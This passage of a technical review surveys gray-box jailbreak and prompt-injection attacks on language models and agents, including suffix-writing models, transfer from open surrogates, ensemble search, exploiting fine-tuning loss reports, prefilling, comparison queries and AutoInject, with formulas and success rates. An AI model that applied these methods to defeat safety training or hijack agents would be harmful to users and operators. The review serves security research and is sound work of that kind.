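The first sum is the usual target-prefix loss, except that the factor $1/t$ gives the earliest tokens $y_t$ the most weight. The second sum penalizes, with strength $\lambda$, suffixes to which an ordinary language model, $p_{\text{base}}$, assigns low probability. This penalty keeps the suffixes readable, which helps them get past filters that flag improbable text.

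Paulus and colleagues call the method gray-box because it needs the target's logprobs but not its gradients. Few attackers could train it through a commercial API, though. At the paper's settings, one 30-token suffix takes about 5,600 measurements of the target's loss, so ten passes through 312 training requests would take about 17.5 million. An attacker would more realistically train the prompt writer against an open model and then send its prompts to a closed one. Used this way, the method is another transfer attack.

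Training the prompt writer against a 7B target took about 16 hours on two GPUs. Once trained, it wrote a suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG needed about 20 minutes to optimize one. On new requests to Vicuna-7B, the prompt writer succeeded 33.4% of the time with one suffix per request and 87.5% of the time with ten. On Llama-2-7B, it succeeded 7.7% of the time with ten suffixes per request. That rose to 46.1% when the researchers first trained it on suffixes they had found by attacking Vicuna-13B.

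A prompt writer trained against Vicuna-13B also did better on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than a single GCG suffix used for all requests. Paulus and colleagues attribute this to the suffixes being varied and fitted to each request. Their main results count any answer without a refusal phrase as a success, which includes some harmless answers. In one example, the suffix turned a request about bullying people online into a question about recognizing such bullying. With a stricter grader, the success rate on Vicuna-7B with ten suffixes per request fell from 87.5% to 72.8%.

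Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment*, skip the training altogether. In their attack, LIAR, an unmodified copy of the small 2019 model GPT-2 continues the request with up to 30 tokens. The attacker samples many continuations and tries each on the target. This needs neither logprobs nor gradients, so LIAR is a black-box attack. For a version of the gap between LIAR and an ideal prompt writer, they prove the bound

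$$\text{gap} \le \frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\rho^* \,\|\, \rho_0)}{N-1}$$

where $N$ is the number of samples, $\rho_0$ is the distribution of suffixes that GPT-2 writes and $\rho^*$ is the ideal one. Doubling the number of samples roughly halves the bound. But if the suffixes that work on a target look nothing like GPT-2's writing, the divergence is large and the bound promises little. Beetham and colleagues themselves warn that the guarantee may not hold up in real conditions.

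An earlier version of *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) reports that 100 samples per request succeeded on 97.1% of requests to Vicuna-7B, close to AdvPrompter's 99.0%, but on only 3.9% of requests to Llama-2-7B. Many tries with ordinary text can therefore defeat a weakly defended model, but a better-defended one requires suffixes that GPT-2 rarely writes.

### Why transfer is uneven

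A model's internal activations offer part of the explanation. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes on each of four small open models, 100 for each of 100 harmful requests. They then tested each suffix on the other requests to the same model. To explain the results, they used the refusal direction, an idea from earlier research:

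$$v = \bar{a}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$$

Here $\bar{a}_{\text{harmful}}$ is the model's average activation, at one layer, over a set of harmful prompts, and $\bar{a}_{\text{harmless}}$ is the same for harmless prompts. Adding $v$ to the activations makes the model refuse harmless requests, and subtracting it reduces refusals of harmful ones. The effect of a suffix can then be measured as a push away from refusal:

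$$\Delta = \langle a_{\text{request}}, v \rangle - \langle a_{\text{request+suffix}}, v \rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for the dot product, which measures how far an activation points in the direction of $v$. A large $\Delta$ means the suffix makes the request look much less like something to refuse.

Suffixes with a stronger push worked on more requests. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 4 on Llama 3.2 and 35 on Llama 2. Similarity between the original and new requests predicted success only weakly. Ball and colleagues also added a reward for this push to GCG's loss, which raised the success rate on Llama 3.2 from 1.4% to 2.1%. This supports a causal link between the push and success, although the improvement is small in absolute terms.

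Suffixes optimized on Llama 3.2 often transferred to Qwen 2.5, which is easier to jailbreak, but suffixes optimized on Qwen rarely transferred to Llama. One possible reason is that a weak suffix is enough to jailbreak a model with weak safety training, so the search on that model never has to find a stronger one. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern with attacks that use a simulated conversation instead of a suffix. The largest open model in that study was much less vulnerable to attacks developed on the other models, and the paper recommends using larger open models as surrogates.

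Further training can also stop suffixes from transferring between closely related models. *Snare* (2026) tested suffixes on base models and on versions adapted with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Far fewer suffixes worked on the adapted versions. An attacker who correctly guesses which open model a product is built on may therefore still fail, because the company may have trained its copy further.

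Differences between tokenizers also cause trouble. A search may find a suffix made of the tokens "abc" and "def", while the target's tokenizer splits the same text into "abcd" and "ef". Hayase and colleagues avoided this by converting each candidate to text and splitting it again with each model's own tokenizer before measuring the loss.

Long suffixes can also fit the surrogate too closely. Nurlanov and colleagues found that suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama 2, the model they were optimized on, but suffixes of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini. A longer suffix gives the search more room to exploit quirks of the surrogate that the target may not share.

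### Optimizing on several models at once

An attacker can reduce this overfitting by looking for a suffix that works on several surrogates. GCG struggles to do this across tokenizers. Llama 2's gradient, for example, has one number per position for each of its 32,000 tokens, while Qwen's has one for each of 151,643. RAILS, the random search by Nurlanov and colleagues, avoids the problem by adding up losses instead:

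$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ens}}(s) = \sum_j w_j\, \mathcal{L}_j\big(\text{tok}_j(s)\big)$$

where $s$ is the text of the prompt, $\text{tok}_j$ splits it into the tokens of model $j$, and $\mathcal{L}_j$ is the loss on that model. The weights $w_j$ are higher for models that still refuse. The attacker runs all of these models locally and has their gradients, but gains flexibility by ignoring them.

The table shows how often the resulting suffixes worked on three closed models, with up to 20 suffixes per request.

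| Models used in the search | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 14.6% | 31.7% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna | 70.7% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Qwen | 78.0% | 14.6% | 46.3% |
| Vicuna + Qwen | 78.0% | 12.2% | 34.1% |
| Llama 2 + Vicuna + Qwen | 82.9% | 12.2% | 51.2% |
| Llama 3 + Vicuna + Qwen | 61.0% | 22.0% | 41.5% |

The paper's headline results are 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2%, but no single set of models achieved all three. The set that did best on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini reached only 12.2% on GPT-4 Turbo, and an attacker wouldn't know in advance which set to use for a given target. All the rates are consistent with a test of 41 requests. If the test was that small, the improvement on GPT-4 Turbo from 12.2% to 22.0% amounts to four requests.

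Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that combining tokenizers is the main reason for the better transfer. Some results support this. Adding Qwen to Llama 2 helped more than adding Vicuna, which, unlike Qwen, shares Llama 2's tokenizer. But Qwen was also trained differently, which could have the same effect.

The results for Llama 3 are harder to explain by tokenizers alone. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo use the same tokenizer, and Llama 3's vocabulary contains all of its tokens. But adding Llama 3 to Vicuna and Qwen raised the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo by about 10 points and lowered it on GPT-3.5 Turbo by 17. Something else about the models, perhaps their safety training, must also matter.

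### Transfer to newer models

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) calls transfer a major vulnerability of closed models. The paper argues that no black-box method can produce universal jailbreaks that work on large frontier models, but that attackers can optimize them on open models, which now come in many sizes, and reuse them on closed ones. The measured results for suffixes are more modest. Xu and colleagues used their TAO-Attack to optimize a single suffix on Vicuna-7B, and it succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Its success rates on GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2 Flash were low, though higher than those of the older GCG methods.

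Beetham and colleagues reported higher rates on a newer model, allowing 100 attempts per request. Prompts from an AdvPrompter trained against Vicuna-7B succeeded on 61.5% of 104 AdvBench requests to GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, compared with 36.5% for LIAR. On the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, AdvPrompter was only slightly ahead, with 61.5% against 58.7%. Training against a weak open model from 2023 therefore still helped on GPT-4.1, but on Llama 3.3 70B LIAR did slightly better, with 96.2% against 94.2%.

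These rates probably overstate the danger. The judge searched only about the first 30 tokens of each answer for refusal phrases, so a harmless answer could count as a success, and making 100 attempts raises the chance of such an error. Beetham and colleagues acknowledge that a suffix can change what the request asks for without the judge detecting it. Comparing the two attacks is more informative than either rate alone because both had the same number of attempts, but the judge's errors could still inflate one attack's rate more than the other's.

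These suffix tests by Xu, Nurlanov, Beetham and their colleagues include no closed model newer than GPT-4.1. Many later models are reasoning models whose APIs don't return logprobs, so filtering attacks like PAL and GCQ don't work on them in their original form. An attacker can still send such a model prompts from a surrogate or a prompt writer, but can judge whether a prompt came close to working only from the model's answers.

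## Feedback from fine-tuning, prefilling and the model's own answers

Even if a model returns no logprobs, an attacker may have other ways to tell whether a prompt came close to working. The provider's fine-tuning service may report a loss, or the model may pick the more promising of two prompts when asked. Some interfaces also let customers write the first words of the answer, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a prompt that produces them.

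### The loss reported by a fine-tuning service

A fine-tuning service trains a private version of a closed model on prompts and answers that the customer uploads. It may report the training loss so that the customer can see whether training is working. An attacker can upload a candidate attack prompt with the answer they want, and use the service only to read the loss.

The difficulty is that training changes the model. In its simplest form, each training step updates the weights $\theta$ by

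$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \nabla L_t(\theta_t)$$

where $L_t$ is the loss on the $t$-th example and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the update. With an ordinary learning rate, the 500th candidate's loss would come from a noticeably different model than the first candidate's. With a learning rate close to zero, the weights hardly move, so every loss describes what is in effect the original model. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, used this method on Google's Gemini API, and found that the reported losses were the same across a wide range of tiny learning rates.

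To find out what the reported number measured, they compared it with the average logprobs from another Google service, assuming that both ran the same model. The results fit the formula

$$\text{reported loss} \approx K(x) - \sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x,\, y_{1:i-1})$$

where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the chosen answer. The sum is the same quantity that other attacks compute for a target prefix. $K(x)$ is an unknown amount that depends on the prompt, which is a problem because the attacker keeps changing the prompt. A lower reported loss may only mean that $K$ has fallen. For long answers, the sum is so large that $K$ hardly matters. For short answers, Labunets and colleagues made ten versions of a question by adding a random token to each, and picked the one with the lowest reported loss. It wasn't always the best of the ten by logprobs, but it was usually among the top few.

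The service also returned the losses in shuffled order, but it used the same order every time for a given number of examples. The researchers worked out this order by pairing one prompt with increasingly garbled copies of its correct answer. In their illustration, the loss was 16 for the intact answer and rose to 42, 57 and 76 as they garbled one, two and three tokens. They could therefore match losses to examples by sorting the losses, though 7% to 8% of the positions were wrong.

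The attack is a random search over 40 tokens, 20 before a handwritten malicious instruction and 20 after it. Each iteration uses two fine-tuning jobs with 1,000 candidates each. The first job tries 25 random tokens at every position to find the position with the lowest average loss. The second tries 1,000 tokens at that position. A full attack ran for 45 iterations, which meant 90 jobs and 90,000 measured losses, and took about 15 hours on Gemini 1.0 Pro and 60 hours on Gemini 1.5 Flash, both 2024 versions. Google didn't charge for fine-tuning, so the researchers paid only to test the resulting prompts, which cost less than $10 in total.

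These attacks were prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides an instruction in something like a web page, and the user is the victim. The table shows average success rates on 40 examples from PurpleLlama, a security benchmark from Meta.

| | Gemini 1.0 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten instruction alone | 42.5% | 27.5% |
| Search guided by random numbers | 61.3% | 43.8% |
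| Search guided by the reported loss | 82.0% | 65.3% |

The middle row is a control in which the program received random numbers instead of losses. It still did much better than the handwritten instruction, probably because the researchers kept the best prompt from any iteration, which gave even an unguided search many chances. The loss accounts for slightly more than half of the total improvement on each model. It contributed much less when the researchers reused the Gemini 1.5 Flash prompts on Gemini 2.0 Flash, where the loss-guided prompts succeeded 89.0% of the time and the randomly guided ones 85.5%.

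The same signal should work for jailbreaks in principle, because the loss depends only on the prompt and the chosen answer. The attacker could pair a request that the model refuses with a target prefix and search for a suffix that lowers the loss. Labunets and colleagues didn't test this, and the results would probably be weaker. A target prefix is short, so $K$ would distort the score more, and a model can begin with the prefix and still refuse. Providers may also scan uploaded examples for harmful requests, which are easier to recognize than an instruction to misreport the output of some code. Other researchers have evaded such scans by encoding their training data, but an attacker couldn't learn much about the plain prompt from the loss on an encoded one.

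Labunets and colleagues told Google about the attack in November 2024, and Google changed the interface in early April 2025. It raised the minimum learning rate from $10^{-45}$ to $10^{-3}$, so the weights now change during a job. It also raised the minimum batch size from one to four, so each reported loss covers at least four examples and an attacker can't easily match a loss to a single candidate. OpenAI began enforcing a higher minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the researchers had reported anything to it.

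### Writing the start of the answer

To see what prefilling changes, split the probability of a complete answer $y$ into two factors:

$$p(y \mid a) = p(y_{1:H} \mid a) \times p(y_{H+1:n} \mid a,\, y_{1:H})$$

The first factor is the probability that the model opens with the $H$ tokens of the prefix when it receives prompt $a$. The second is the probability that it then writes the rest of the answer, up to token $n$. GCG and random search optimize only the first factor. With prefilling, the attacker writes the opening, so only the second factor matters. The attacker doesn't need search or logprobs.

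Prefilling alone doesn't always work, because the second factor can still be small. Zhu and colleagues found this when they wrote the target prefix into models' answers.

Andriushchenko and colleagues got much better results in 2024 by combining prefilling with their long handwritten template, part of which they moved into the system prompt. The table compares this attack with a transfer attack that used the same template and a suffix optimized on GPT-4. Both columns show results on 50 AdvBench requests, as judged by GPT-4.

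| Model | Suffix from GPT-4 | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96% | 100% |

The biggest difference was on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 2.1, where the transferred suffix never worked. The result for Claude 2.1 is less impressive than it looks, because the attack took up to 100 attempts per request, compared with at most 10 for Claude 2.0, and the judge's false-positive rate on Claude 2.1 was around 20%.

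These results are for models and an interface from 2024. Anthropic stopped accepting prefilled answers with the Claude 4.6 generation, according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from Agno, which makes software for AI agents. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide* confirms that Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error when a request ends with a partial answer, while Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and older models accept such requests. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* describes the same error for its newest flagship models.

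A few models that accept prefilling remain in service. *Create a Message*, the reference page for Anthropic's main API, still lists Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 presumably accepts prefilling because it predates the 4.6 generation, and Anthropic plans to retire it in January 2027. The retirement date for Sonnet 4.5 was November 30, 2026.

The same page describes one exception for newer models. If a model refuses partway through an answer, the customer may receive a token that lets another model continue from the partial text. The token authorizes a single prefill, and the customer has to send the original request and the first model's partial answer with it, so an attacker can't use it to insert their own opening.

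Anthropic now offers other features for ordinary uses of prefilling, such as getting answers in a fixed format. Its Sonnet 5.5 guide lists avoiding unwanted refusals as another former use, and recommends clear instructions in the user's message instead. So honest customers and attackers both used prefilling to avoid refusals, though on different requests.

*JULI* also works on the answer instead of the prompt, using a small add-on network to change the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

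### Asking the model to compare two prompts

An attacker who gets only text could ask the model for a score. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) tried this in an image attack in *Black-Box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*. As a search gradually altered a picture of a dog, they asked Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that the picture contained a dog. Nearly all its ratings were 0, 5 or 95, so they couldn't show small improvements.

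Comparisons worked better. The researchers showed the model two versions of the picture and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog, then checked its choices against its logits. The model sometimes chose the wrong version, but only when the two were almost equal. More often it failed to notice an improvement, which slows a search but doesn't misdirect it.

The search can tolerate small errors, but large ones would ruin it, because most random changes don't help and the model may accept more harmful changes than improvements. Suppose 5 of 100 changes are improvements. If the model accepts half of them and also 5 of the other 95, the search gains from two or three changes and loses from five. It still makes progress if the losses are much smaller than the gains, as they were in this test.

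Zhang and colleagues used this method in a random search for jailbreaks. The program changes part of a suffix and asks the target which version is more likely to get a compliant response, or less likely to get a refusal. It keeps the new suffix if the target picks it, and tests the best prompts by sending them normally. The table shows the results on 50 AdvBench requests. The searches started from the templates of Andriushchenko and colleagues and could use up to 200 queries per request.

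| Target model | Before the search | Search with logprobs | Search with comparisons | Average queries with comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 100% | 100% | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0% | 100% | 100% | 15.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 54% | 100% | 100% | 6.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 28% | 56% | 98% | 4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0% | Not available | 100% | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | Not available | 40% | 79.3 |

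Comparisons did better than logprobs on GPT-4.1 mini. Zhang and colleagues suggest that pushing the model toward "Sure" may trigger its defenses, whereas a question about two prompts looks harmless. However, an average of about five queries leaves room for only a few changes to the suffix, so some successes may have come from trying several prompts rather than from the comparisons. In the fine-tuning experiment, random numbers produced nearly half of the improvement, but Zhang and colleagues don't report a random control for the comparisons.

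The template also mattered, at least on some models. When the attack started from a random suffix without the template, it succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and took about twice as many queries. On Llama-3.1-70B, it still succeeded on 100% of requests.

Comparisons also did about as well as logprobs in prompt injections. In 56 tests, the success rate on GPT-4o rose from 23.2% to 75.0% with comparisons and to 76.8% with logprobs. On images, logprobs were usually far better. The image attack on the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL succeeded 96.5% of the time with logprobs and 21.0% with comparisons. One possible reason is that each change to an image is very small, and the model's comparisons are least reliable when two versions are nearly equal.

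Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable to this attack because they make better comparisons. Results on the open Qwen2.5-VL models support this: the success rate on images rose from 5.3% for the 3B version to 21.0% for the 7B and 47.4% for the 72B. The 3B version always picked the first image, even after the researchers swapped the two, so its answers carried no information.

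The trend is much less clear among closed models. The image attack succeeded 45.6% of the time on Claude Haiku 3.5 but 26.3% on Claude Opus 4, a larger and newer model. The jailbreak attack worked on every request to Claude Sonnet 3.5 and on 40% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Better comparisons may help the attacker, but newer models also tend to have stronger safety training, and these tests don't separate the two effects. A model can also refuse to compare the prompts, as GPT-4o mini consistently did in the jailbreak tests.

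Zhang and colleagues call their attack black-box, which is correct if gray-box access means information beyond the model's text, because the attacker needs only a chat window. But the search works like a gray-box attack because it can detect progress while every prompt is still failing. Instead of logprobs, which measure how likely the model is to write a token, it uses comparisons, which are the model's own predictions about how it would respond. These predictions can be wrong, and developers can train the model not to give them.

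### A graded reward from a yes-or-no result

In all these searches, the attacker needs a way to rank failed prompts. This is especially hard in prompt injections against AI agents, which can send emails or make payments. The attack succeeds only if the agent takes one particular action with the right details, such as the right recipient. Making the agent more compliant in general may not be enough, so the probability of an opening like "Sure" is a poor way to rank prompts.

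Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, address this with AutoInject, which trains a small language model to write suffixes by reinforcement learning. The program samples a group of $K$ suffixes, tries each on the target agent and gives it a reward $R_i$. Training then makes the model more likely to write suffixes that did better than the rest of the group, as measured by

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}{\text{std}(R_1, \ldots, R_K)}$$

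where "std" is the standard deviation. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and all the suffixes fail, every reward equals the mean and the model has nothing to learn from.

AutoInject therefore adds a comparison, an idea that it takes from Zhang and colleagues' attack. A separate feedback model, GPT-4o mini, reads each new suffix alongside the best one so far and predicts which is more likely to work. The program doesn't just take the answer. It reads the logprobs of the two possible answers and turns them into a probability, $r^{\text{pref}}$, that the new suffix is better. The full reward is

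$$R = \alpha\, r^{\text{sec}} + \beta\, r^{\text{util}} + \gamma\, r^{\text{pref}}$$

Here $r^{\text{sec}}$ records whether the agent carried out the attacker's instruction, and $r^{\text{util}}$ records whether it also completed the user's own task. The coefficients $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ weight the parts, and $\gamma$ changes during training so that the predictions don't outweigh real successes.

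Suppose four suffixes all fail at both tasks, and the feedback model gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Their values of $\hat{A}_i$ are about −1.3, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.3, so training favors the last two even though neither worked.

The logprobs in this method come from the feedback model, so the target doesn't have to return any. But the attacker must see whether the agent took the action and, for the $r^{\text{util}}$ term, whether the user's task succeeded. An attacker who can't see these results can train on other models and tasks, then send the finished suffixes to the target, as in a transfer attack.

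The main tests used AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injections against agents. AutoInject succeeded on 58.0% of the tests with Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best handwritten template. The rates on GPT-5 nano were 11.5% and 1.6%. AutoInject also reached 21.9% on Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose training against prompt injection had stopped the templates completely.

AutoInject's advantage over templates comes partly from having more attempts, since it could make up to 260 queries per test and a template is a single fixed prompt. It is fairer to compare it with other searches that have a similar query limit, and Chen and colleagues report that it also outperformed GCG, TAP and an adapted version of random search.

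The agent completed the user's task more often under attack than without one, at 90.2% compared with 80.4% on GPT-5 nano. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the reward for completing that task. The stopping rule could also raise the rate, because the program tries suffixes until one achieves both goals or the budget runs out, while the score without an attack doesn't benefit from repeated attempts.

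## How gray-box and white-box attacks compare in measured tests

Several gray-box attacks have higher published success rates than GCG, the standard white-box attack, even though they work without gradients. In most of these comparisons, the gray-box attack had some other advantage, such as a better starting prompt or more attempts at the end. The few tests that keep other conditions equal suggest that gradients make a suffix search somewhat more efficient, and that attackers can compensate for lacking them in other ways.

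### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Ideally, a researcher would run the same search with and without gradients and change nothing else, including the model and its system prompt. Park and colleagues tried 15 role prompts of the kind that users share, and these changed one attack's success rate from 14% to between 4% and 64%, depending on the prompt.

The attacks being compared also have to be tested on the same requests and scored by the same judge, because a judge's error rate depends on the answers it classifies. Gao found that HarmBench's classifier missed 2.6% of the harmful answers in one sample. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) labeled 2,000 answers by hand for *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* and found that the same classifier missed 18% of the harmful ones.

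For a fair comparison, both attacks should also optimize a suffix of the same length, inside the same surrounding text, from the same starting point, and measure the loss equally often. They should pick their final prompts the same way, since an attack that submits 20 prompts, or checks its prompts with a judge first, has an advantage over one that submits only the prompt with the lowest loss.

The table applies these conditions to the main published comparisons with GCG or its descendants.

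| Comparison | Requests and judge | Text around the suffix | Search budget | Final selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurlanov and colleagues, bare search | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, full RAILS | Same | Same | Same | Different |
| Nurlanov and colleagues, headline results | Different for some models | Different for some attacks | Different | Different |
| Hayase and colleagues, Vicuna-7B | Same | Same | Same | Same |
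| Andriushchenko and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | GCG result from another paper | Different | Different | Different |
| Boreiko and colleagues, ten models | Same | Different | Different | Different |
| *Claudini*, GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | Same | Same | Same | Same |

### Searches with equal budgets

Nurlanov and colleagues compared a stripped-down version of their attack, RAILS, with GCG on Llama-2-7B. Both attacks optimized a 20-token suffix with 250,000 loss evaluations and submitted one prompt per request. RAILS succeeded on 42% of requests (±4 points) and GCG on 45% (±5 points).

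A difference of 3 points is too small to rank the two attacks. If the margins are standard errors, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{4^2 + 5^2} \approx 6.4$ points, and the results would be consistent with anything from a 16-point lead for GCG to a 10-point lead for RAILS. A very large advantage for gradients would then be unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible.

The full version of RAILS reached 80%, and Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that choosing good candidates matters more than having gradients. However, RAILS uses a classifier to choose its candidates, and GCG had no such step in this test. GCG also evaluates hundreds of thousands of suffixes, so a white-box attacker could save these and choose among them in the same way.

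Better selection helps gradient attacks, since it accounted for much of BOSS's improvement over plain GCG on the same model. The difference between 80% and 45% therefore comes mostly from the selection step, which both gray-box and white-box attackers could use.

The headline results for RAILS, 90.2% on Llama 2 compared with 43.9% for GCG, are harder to interpret. RAILS achieved its result with 410,000 to 614,000 evaluations and up to 20 final prompts per request, while GCG's usual settings allow 256,000 evaluations.

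Nurlanov and colleagues compared RAILS with results for other attacks taken from two earlier papers, which used different test conditions. On Llama 3, they list success rates of 92.7% for RAILS and 9.0% for GCG. The GCG figure matches that of Boreiko and colleagues, who gave every model the system prompt written to make Llama 2 safer. In Xiao's tests of TACS, plain GCG succeeded on 20.5% of requests to Llama 3.

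Hayase and colleagues came closer to the ideal experiment by running their improved version of GCG, which concentrates on the most promising position in the suffix, both with gradients and with random replacements. They tried to make Vicuna-7B output exact harmful strings, so they didn't need a judge to score the results.

With gradients, the improved search needed about half as many loss evaluations as the original GCG to reach the same success rate. With random replacements, it still did about 30% better than the original, which means it needed about 70% to 77% as many evaluations, depending on what "30% better" means. Gradients therefore saved roughly a third of the evaluations the improved search needed without them.

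A saving of this size is compatible with the near tie between RAILS and GCG, because late in a long search, a third more or fewer evaluations may change the success rate by only a few points, a difference too small for the RAILS test to detect. It also helps explain how a gray-box attack can beat the original GCG, since a better search strategy can help more than gradients do. However, Vicuna-7B is an easy target from 2023, and gradients may save more or fewer evaluations on a model with stronger safety training.

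Two gray-box attacks can also get very different results from the same information. Hayase and colleagues adapted AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm that recombines handwritten prompts, to the exact-string task. AutoDAN uses the same loss as their own attack, GCQ, but one version produced 1 of the 574 strings and the other produced none. AutoDAN's prompts were about 70 tokens long, and GCQ's were 20. AutoDAN's default settings allowed only about as many queries as 128 iterations of GCQ, so a longer run might have done better.

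*Claudini* is the broadest comparison at equal computation, and its most successful attack, I-GCG, uses gradients. The paper compares 33 published attacks, including gradient-free searches and descendants of GCG. Each attack optimized a 30-token suffix against GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, a 2025 model, and was allowed $3 \times 10^{17}$ arithmetic operations.

The attacks in this test could change only the suffix, so the gradient-free searches that normally use handwritten templates had to run without them. The result still doesn't isolate the value of gradients, because I-GCG differs from the gradient-free attacks in other ways.

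### How much the template and the starting point contribute

Andriushchenko and colleagues report a 100% success rate for random search on Llama-2-7B and list 54% for GCG. These results don't show that attackers do better without gradients, because random search also used a long handwritten template and self-transfer from easier requests. The GCG figure comes from an earlier paper and is for a suffix added to the plain request.

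They also tested many of these parts separately. The table shows success rates on 50 AdvBench requests, with a dash where they report no separate result.

| Model and template | Template alone | With random search | With random search and self-transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-7B | 20% | 84% | 100% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100% | – | – |
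| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | – | 96% |
| GPT-4o, custom template | 72% | – | 100% |
| R2D2, standard template | 8% | – | 12% |
| R2D2, template containing an example | 90% | 100% | – |

The contributions of the template and the search differ greatly between models. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the template accounted for all of the attack's success, while on Llama-3-8B it never succeeded without the search. R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG, withstood the standard template even with a search, but a template containing an example of an unwanted answer succeeded 90% of the time before any search began.

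The standard template also failed completely on GPT-4o, and random search barely improved the result. A custom template reached a 72% success rate without a suffix search, but Andriushchenko and colleagues used logprobs to decide how to rewrite the template. An attacker who saw only refusals would have had much less information to guide the rewriting.

The template may also have helped on Llama-2-7B, where it scored 0% alone. Bare RAILS, which has no template, succeeded on 42% of requests to this model with 250,000 evaluations. Random search inside the template reached 50% with up to 10,000 iterations, usually in a single run. The comparison is rough because the two teams used different requests and judges, but it suggests that the template cut the number of evaluations about 25-fold.

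White-box attackers can also use templates and good starting points. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) examines defenses meant to stop a model from writing the word "purple". GCG needed longer suffixes, more iterations and sometimes a handmade starting suffix when models had extra training against such attacks. Suffixes from these runs were also useful starting points for attacks on Llama 2. GCG's 54% therefore probably understates what a white-box attacker could do on Llama-2-7B. Researchers would have to run GCG with the same template and starting suffixes as random search to find out.

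Even a text-only attack can have a higher published success rate than GCG. Andriushchenko and colleagues cite a 92% success rate on Llama-2-7B for Persuasive Adversarial Prompts, which uses a language model to make the request more persuasive. That attack had ten attempts per request, and its success rate fell to 46% with one attempt.

### Five attacks on the same requests

Boreiko and colleagues removed some of these differences by running five attacks on the same 300 HarmBench requests, with the same judge and system prompt for all models. Only GCG needs the weights. Random search, AutoDAN and BEAST use the target's probabilities, and BEAST builds its suffix one token at a time. In PAIR, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request based on the target's answers. The table shows six of the ten models.

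| Model | GCG | Random search | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 36% | 82% | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10% | 97% | 2% | 5% | 4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1% | 95% | 3% | 14% | 2% |
| Gemma-7B | 14% | 46% | 15% | 0% | 9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 32% | 94% | 61% | 10% | 27% |
| Vicuna-13B | 70% | 98% | 67% | 32% | 19% |
| Average of all ten models | 28% | 89% | 22% | 10% | 13% |

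Judge errors can't explain random search's lead over GCG. Even if the judge missed 18% of the harmful answers GCG obtained and none of those from random search, GCG's average would rise only to about 34%. But random search kept its handwritten template, while GCG again added a suffix to the plain request. The attacks also followed different stopping rules, and random search uses a judge during the search to decide whether a prompt has worked.

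GCG beat BEAST, which has no template, on nine of the ten models. This is weak evidence for the value of gradients, because BEAST's search is also more restricted than GCG's. The bare search in RAILS, which doesn't have this restriction, roughly tied with GCG on Llama-2-7B.

The gap depends heavily on the model. GCG's success rate was 36% on Llama-2-7B and 10% on Llama-3.1-8B, while random search's was 82% and 97%. Random search did worst on Gemma-7B. That model soon gave the target word a high probability, but it often refused immediately afterward, so the score guiding the search was misleading.

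Results for a single attack can vary just as much between papers. On Llama-2-7B, the random-search attack succeeded on 100% of requests in tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, 82% in tests by Boreiko and colleagues, and 2% in tests by Park and colleagues under default conditions. The Andriushchenko and Park tests used the same 50 AdvBench requests, and both used GPT-4 to judge the answers. The number of iterations or the starting suffix may explain the difference. Either way, a success rate from one paper is a poor baseline for an attack tested in another.

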